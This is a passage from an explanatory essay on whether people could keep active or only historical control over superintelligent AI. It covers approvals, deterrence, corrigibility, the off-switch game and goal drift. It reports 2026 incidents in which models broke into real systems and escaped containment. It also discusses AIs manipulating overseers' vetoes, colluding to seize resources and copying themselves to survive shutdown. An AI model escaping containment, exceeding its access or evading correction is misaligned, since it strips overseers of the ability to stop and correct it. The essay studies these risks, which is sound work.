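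Luuk's simulations compare how fast an ordinary researcher and a superintelligent one finish when the superintelligent one is nine times as likely to pick the best idea deliberately. When most of the knowledge already existed and there were no useless ideas, the superintelligent researcher finished only 1.8 times as fast. With three useless ideas for every potentially useful one, it finished 7.5 times as fast, but mainly because the ordinary researcher had slowed down. So a superintelligence gains its biggest advantage on problems that need a lot of searching, and in the physical world each test takes time.

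Compulsory approvals reduce AI's speed advantage further. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and an AI 10 days, and each then has to wait 30 days for permission. The totals are 130 and 40 days, so the AI is about 3 times as fast instead of 10 times. In one of Luuk's simulations of digital work, approvals cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But the AI still finishes first, and 40 days may be too little time for anyone to notice a problem and respond.

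The model also limits the advantage by definition. If an ordinary researcher deliberately picks the best idea 10% of the time, no rival can do so more than ten times as often. In the model, a superintelligence can't think of ideas that would never occur to people, or combine earlier results in new ways.

MIRI agrees that a mind 10,000 times as fast wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car 100 times as fast wouldn't make shopping 100 times as quick. But it thinks that intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because their tests are easy to run, while the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because they can do few real tests. A very fast thinker could prepare for every project the way those designers do. It could also work with microbes or tiny machines, which give results sooner than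 large ones. Luuk answers that even the best theories need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

Both sides accept that software is different, because an AI can test a program in seconds. Luuk therefore recommends that the most important digital actions also require something physical, such as a key or the approval of several people. MIRI might reply that every complex system has a flaw and a superintelligence would find it. In that case, Luuk says, restrictions would be futile and alignment would be the only protection left. But the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before the defenders responded.

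### The testing incidents of 2026

Recent incidents show that restrictions can fail long before AI is superintelligent. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged the models' behavior in four cases misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. It did not cover a separate case that British government testers had reported.

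The incidents support Luuk's emphasis on permissions, since the models reached the internet through a human error and didn't have to outwit anyone. They also fit MIRI's description of systems that keep pursuing a task when they should stop. They aren't evidence that AI systems secretly plan to escape, but the lack of concealment is only slightly reassuring, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide its actions.

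OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from an otherwise ordinary kind of agent so that it would do well on a hacking test. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway and hoping one avoids crashing for long enough to win a contest. Newport expects companies that behave like this to cause more hacking incidents, not human extinction, and thinks ordinary safety rules could prevent those incidents.

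### Can anyone build it, and what could it do?

Newport mainly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build a superintelligence. Nobody knows how to build one or whether it is possible, and Newport thinks it would take many major innovations beyond making language models larger. The companies expect their models to help design better ones, but Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

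The growing share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete is some evidence for the old idea that AI could speed up its own development. Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up the company's progress.

Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that present methods could go further. The ideal agent AIXI predicts what will happen and then plans, and training a large model to predict vast amounts of data can be seen as a rough approximation of the prediction step. They find no fundamental theoretical barrier to taking this approach as far as superintelligence. But they call the argument incomplete, and note that current models are still weak at learning continuously and making robust plans. If Newport is right, the takeover argument could still be sound, but the danger would be more distant.

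A superintelligence would also have limits. Genewein and colleagues list several:

- No signal can travel faster than light, and computation requires a minimum amount of energy.
- Some experiments, such as those on living things or whole economies, take time and are too complex to simulate accurately.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials.
- Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well anyone can predict or control events.
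- Some problems require impractical amounts of computing, and others have no general solution at all.

These limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but Genewein and colleagues say it is still hard to tell from them whether a particular ability, such as curing aging, is possible. Many of the limits are also far beyond anything people can do. For example, a signal at the speed of light can travel halfway around the world in about a fifteenth of a second.

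An AI also doesn't have to be perfect to win. Stockfish can't calculate most chess positions through to the end of the game, but neither can humans, and it beats all of them. The limits on experiments and construction are more useful to people. An AI that needed new factories would take time to build them, and people might notice.

### Would several rival AIs protect people?

People may have more influence if no single AI has a decisive advantage. Bales suggests that people could ally with some AI systems against others. Even if the allied systems were weaker than a hostile one, they would reduce its advantage and make an attack riskier.

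But the systems might prefer to ally with one another. Suppose five equally powerful AIs could either fight until one owned everything or agree to take what people have and divide it equally. Each would get a fifth on average either way, but agreeing would avoid the damage of a war. Bales notes that such a binding contract could make a takeover attractive even to systems with modest goals, if the takeover was easy enough. The AIs would need to trust one another or have some way to enforce the deal.

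People would also need something to offer. Bales cites a study which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that having many trading partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. An AI that could trade with other AIs would similarly depend less on people. Allies can also become rulers, as happened when the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs and then became subjects of the Spanish king.

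### Deterrence between states

Governments might prevent any country from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to building one would threaten all its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start by spying and covertly interfering with the AI's training, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.

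If every country expects this response, none should try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that has helped to prevent nuclear war. They believe it already exists, because AI projects are easy to attack. Burying a data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

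This kind of deterrence works only if countries know what their rivals are doing, can stop it, and make clear in advance what they won't tolerate. They also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots, which is hard if AI research speeds up gradually inside companies that also run chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that could examine a site and report only whether it was following the rules.

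Leaders may also accept enormous risks to avoid losing an AI race. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

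Even if deterrence worked, it would give governments power over AI projects, not over a finished superintelligence. A system that had already copied itself to computers around the world could survive the bombing of the data center where it began. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff could delay superintelligence, but they don't expect it to last for decades.

MIRI instead wants governments to use the time to impose a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until people know how to align it, which it expects to take a long time, possibly several generations of researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would obey a ban they couldn't verify. But both want governments to track advanced AI chips and to be able to shut down a dangerous project before it succeeds.

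## Would human control survive only in choices already made?

While a space probe is in radio contact with Earth, engineers can correct its course or switch off an instrument. If its receiver fails, the probe keeps following the program they wrote. The engineers still influence where it goes through that program, but they can no longer change it.

Once AI is far enough ahead of people, they might have only historical control over it. Historical control is influence that persists only through earlier choices, such as how developers trained a system or which institutions governments set up, and that nobody can revise any more. People would no longer have active control, which is the ability to change a system's goals, override it or shut it down. Vinge came close to making this claim in 1993, when he wrote that people would be free to set the "initial conditions".

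Control through earlier choices could still matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. It suggests, for example, spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries. Lock-in, where a choice becomes practically impossible to reverse, protects good choices, but the risk is that it preserves bad ones too.

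### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case that active control would fail. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, says that meaningful control requires five things. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that they couldn't do this with a superintelligence:

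1. Control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever restrictions they started with.
2. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that controlling it would be either impossible or meaningless.
3. Developers are racing one another, companies save money by delegating to AI, and systems might spread on their own. Under these conditions, people would not use strong controls even if they had them.

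The second argument is the most distinctive because it doesn't need a hostile AI. Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. A company year feels like about a week to the executive, and nearly 17 company days pass during the executive's eight-hour night. If the executive works eight hours of each of their own days and spends five minutes on each decision, they make 96 decisions in 50 company days, or about two per company day.

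Even loyal staff can't wait for their chief. Clark's summary of the essay in *Import AI 435* describes how the company would develop well-meaning ways to "route around" its chief, until it could run without waiting for anyone. Aguirre gave a similar example on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* in July 2025. Someone a thousand times faster than their boss is told to invent a fusion reactor and needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. An answer would take hours or days, so they would probably decide for themselves.

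But people already control organizations that act faster than they do. Shareholders who meet only once a year can still replace a company's directors, because auditors, regulators and courts work at roughly the company's speed and enforce the shareholders' rights. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be a chain of AI overseers, which people would also have to trust.

The executive could also make the company wait, for instance by requiring approval for any large contract. In Luuk's simulations, compulsory approvals took away much of a superintelligent system's speed advantage. But the faster the company is, the more it gains by getting rid of the approvals.

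Aguirre calls control of a superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but he accepts that formally verified systems might make it possible in principle, if developers built them with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. This would require an almost complete reversal of how developers work today. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* therefore mainly supports the claims that control gets harder as the gap between AI and human intelligence grows and that it will probably fail under present conditions.

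### What needs understanding, and what needs only a switch?

Aguirre's five properties would not all fail at the same point, because some depend on understanding the system much more than others:

| Property | What a simple mechanism can do | What still takes understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | Cut the power | Knowing when to do it |
| Decision override | Block a particular action | Knowing which actions are bad |
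| Behavioral boundaries | Keep the system off the internet | Limiting effects, such as "do no harm" |
| Goal modification | Replace one set of instructions with another | Knowing what the system will do with the new ones |
| Comprehensibility | Record everything the system does | Making sense of the record |

A switch alone gives people very limited control. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1984 that A controls B if A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Someone with a car's ignition key but no steering wheel can choose only whether the engine runs.

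An off switch can also work and still be useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who intervene need enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. An organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. For example, if AI manages a city's water supply and nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand, the mayor can't turn off the AI without cutting off the city's water.

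Aguirre expects this to happen gradually through delegation. In an earlier essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". He writes that people would eventually be no more able to turn off the AI systems than the internet or capitalism. The comparison is useful because many people can physically switch off parts of the internet, but almost nobody could accept the consequences of switching off all of it.

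Aguirre's list doesn't include undoing what a system has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies real failures of AI agents, treats limiting an action beforehand, stopping it while it happens and reversing it afterwards as the same ability at three different times. One user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If its designers had allowed it only to report what it found, it would have returned a list. Users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police entering an apartment.

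The paper points out that people can undo an action only if someone designed the operation to keep what is needed to reverse it. For example, a user can recover a deleted file if the software made a backup first. So even this kind of active control depends on an earlier choice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks may be impossible when an agent takes consequential and irreversible actions. For instance, nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

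### Approving a successor nobody can predict

Developers make their most important choices about a system before they release it, so they have to decide in advance whether it will be safe. But Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who approves a smarter successor must also do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. This is true both for people and for an AI that designs its own replacement.

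The approval has to rest on general statements about the design. Suppose a city is considering a traffic-light controller that manages traffic better than any engineer. The engineers can't predict when a given light will change. But they can check that the lights will never show green in two conflicting directions, whatever the controller decides, if a separate circuit blocks such signals. Real traffic lights have circuits like this. It would be much harder to check that the controller will make the city a better place to live, because that has no such simple connection to the design.

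An AI that insisted on proof would face a further difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same policy. It would first want to prove that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI has to show that its own rules are trustworthy. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't even prove its own consistency. The AI could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

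This obstacle affects only systems that require certainty. People appoint new managers on good evidence rather than proof, and an AI could approve its successors the same way, with some chance of a mistake each time.

Human developers already face a version of this decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to analyze than those industries because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

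Evidence is especially scarce about the biggest step, from human-level to superhuman AI. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and is now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. According to a summary of a podcast interview by Reed (2026), he also thinks there is no compelling evidence that the plans will still work after that step.

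### How quickly goals could drift

Even a small chance of error becomes important when systems keep building their own successors. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated rounds of oversight. If each generation independently keeps the original goals with probability *p*, the chance that they survive *n* generations is *p*^*n*:

| Chance per generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
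| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These probabilities are invented, and real goals might change a little at a time, but the table shows how reliable purely historical control would have to be. Even a method that works 99% of the time would probably fail within 100 generations.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method for passing on goals works every time, and a 10% chance that a flaw makes it fail in one generation out of ten. The chance of failure in the first generation is again 1%, but the goals have a 90% chance of surviving 100 generations, rather than 37%, because nearly all the risk lies in whether the method has the flaw. In that case, it would be worth putting a lot of effort into checking the method before the first generation.

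Drift could also slow if more capable systems were better at preserving their goals. If the chance of failure started at 1% and halved with each generation, the goals would have a 98% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if the chance of failure started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each generation, because each successor was harder to check than the last, the goals would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 100 generations.

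Active control makes a big difference to these figures. Suppose every generation has a 1% chance of losing the goals, but once they are lost, people have a 10% chance in each later generation of noticing and restoring them. In the long run, the share of generations with the right goals is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

So a correction that usually fails does about as well over 100 generations as making the original method ten times as reliable. Unlike the original method, it doesn't get worse after that. This assumes that losing the goals does no irreversible damage before the correction works, and that the system with the wrong goals allows the correction.

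People might not want their goals to last forever anyway. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their views on slavery and voting rights permanent, the result would have been a disaster. A system whose goals can't drift is safe only if those goals were right to begin with or if people can still change them.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

The main proposal for letting people keep exercising control is to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that the systems let people correct them and shut them down. Nate Soares and colleagues popularized the idea in 2015. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

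Obeying a shutdown order is only part of corrigibility. An AI could shut down whenever anyone told it to but talk its overseers out of ever giving the order. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They also mathematically define one version, shutdown instructability, and prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user.

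Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an AI might have an incentive to let people switch it off if it was unsure what they wanted. In their off-switch game, an AI has a plan that might be good or bad for a human. It can carry out the plan at once, or propose it and let the human decide whether to switch the AI off.

Suppose the AI's plan is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the AI estimates an 80% chance that it is good. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human can always tell good plans from bad ones and stops the bad ones, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. An AI that aims to do what is best for the human will therefore ask, and has an incentive to keep the off switch working.

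But the human may make mistakes, blocking some good plans and allowing some bad ones. The AI should then ask only if the human's error rate is low enough:

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

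As the AI learns more about what people want, it gains less by asking them, and it would gain nothing if it were certain. The human also has to be more accurate to be worth asking. Waiting for an answer delays the AI, which is a bigger drawback for a system that thinks 50 times as fast as the person it is asking. So the incentive to accept correction is strongest when the AI knows little about what people want, and it weakens as the capability gap grows.

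This would be harmless if the AI became confident only when it was right. But an AI that was certain and wrong would have just as little reason to listen, and that is when correction matters most. The game also assumes that the AI cares about what is good for the human, so it offers no way to make a misaligned AI accept correction.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that once an AI no longer expects to learn anything from an override, it has a reason to make one less likely, whatever its goal, as long as it can achieve that goal without the person who holds the veto. The AI doesn't have to want to hurt anyone. If its goal is human welfare, destroying humanity would make no sense, but managing people's vetoes could still help. It might, for example, schedule difficult decisions for days when the overseers are busy, or arrange things so that stopping it is always inconvenient. In the extreme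 case, people would formally hold a veto but never be able to use it.

Nayebi's safety scores avoid the problem of fading uncertainty, because they give the AI a reason to wait for approval even when it is sure the plan is good. But developers would first have to get the AI to adopt those scores, and the guarantee extends to many decisions only if the AI is very short-sighted.

### If the system could refuse

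A corrigible superintelligence would obey people even though it could overpower them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes corrigibility as both the most important requirement for such a system and the most paradoxical. If the system accepts limits because it values accepting them, people have to solve the alignment problem to control it. The paper also considers that a capable AI might accept correction because it found human trust useful. People would then keep control only as long as their trust remained useful to the AI.

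Control that depends on the system's permission can arguably still be control. Generals in a democracy could overthrow the government, but they obey elected politicians, including ones they dislike, and it would be odd to say that the politicians don't control the army. Aguirre says on *Clearer Thinking* that employees who disagree with their boss but follow orders are under the boss's control, while parents who do everything for their children's safety are not under the children's control.

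Dennett's definition suggests testing whether the system would still obey if people wanted something it thought was a mistake. If it would, people have control, even though the system could refuse. A system that obeys only when it agrees may be aligned, but people don't control it. The British monarch, for example, can still legally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. In practice, the monarch would approve a very different set of laws just as readily, though someone who saw only that every law receives royal approval might think the monarch decides which laws pass.

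Researchers can test this by giving a model harmless orders that it has reason to think unwise, but a model that intended to refuse later could also pass. Generals also differ from a superintelligence because they need soldiers to follow them, and soldiers may refuse to join a coup. The paper on governance gives the Roman dictatorship as a warning. In an emergency, Rome gave one official nearly unlimited power, traditionally for no more than six months, and for centuries most dictators gave it back. But Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The paper argues that emergency powers tend to expand when the conditions that restrain them weaken. A dictator's advantages were also limited and depended on other Romans, while a superintelligence's advantages might not be limited or depend on people.

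Permitted control also depends partly on past choices. People can give new orders today because developers trained the AI to be willing to obey. If a later generation of AI lacked that willingness, people might have no way to restore it.

### Constitutions and trusts

Human institutions already combine historical and active control. A constitution binds people who weren't born when it was written. Americans can amend theirs with the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and have done so 27 times. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would remove the protection of human dignity, but allows the German people to replace the whole document.

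A charitable trust lets a donor decide how other people will use money long after the donor has died. Courts can change the trust's purpose when the original one no longer makes sense. Francis Jackson, an American abolitionist who died in 1861, left money for a campaign against slavery. Slavery was illegal by the time a Massachusetts court ruled on the trust in 1867, so the court directed the money toward helping people who had been enslaved.

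These arrangements suggest how people could avoid both drift and lock-in. Developers could give an AI firm goals along with a procedure for amending them, and make some protections harder to change than others. Early mistakes would last if the goals were too hard to amend, but if they were too easy to amend, whoever gained control of the procedure could rewrite them, and the AI could manipulate the people who vote on amendments.

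The comparison fails on enforcement, however. Dead authors and donors rely on living judges, officials and voters to enforce their wishes, and these people are about as capable as the dead were. They can reinterpret the rules, and they can abolish an institution that becomes intolerable. If people wanted to amend a superintelligence's goals, the system itself might interpret the amendment and carry it out. People would have a right to change its goals but might depend on the system to respect that right.

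### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Developers still have active control of today's AI, and OpenAI used it twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety.

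In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the new security measures were not enough. On September 20, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

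OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It also planned a new training run with better alignment rather than resume training the model that had escaped. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was running its most advanced training without live internet access and using its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

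This is real progress. In September, the model kept running for two and a half hours after someone knew about the problem. If that person had ordered a halt at once and the new system had worked, the delay would have been 35 seconds. But a faster halt is much less useful if nobody notices the problem any sooner. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and the people and monitors took up to 18 minutes to reach that point. For a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, 18 minutes is like 15 hours of work, and 35 seconds is like half an hour. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure MIRI uses, 18 minutes would be like four months.

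The pauses are also weak evidence that people could control an AI far more intelligent than they are. The model that escaped was looking for an answer to a research question, and nothing in the reports suggests that it tried to prevent the shutdown. It ran on OpenAI's own computers, where a person could stop it by hand after the automatic system failed. The staff could also work out afterwards what it had done and how to prevent another escape. A superintelligence might have copied itself elsewhere or avoided triggering the alert.

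OpenAI could also absorb the losses from stopping. An 11-day pause lost it time and money in a competitive industry, and it accepted that loss twice in two months, which counts against the view that competition always prevents companies from using their controls. But nobody outside the company needed those training runs to continue. If OpenAI's models had been running power grids and hospitals, an 11-day halt could have done far more harm than the incident that prompted it.
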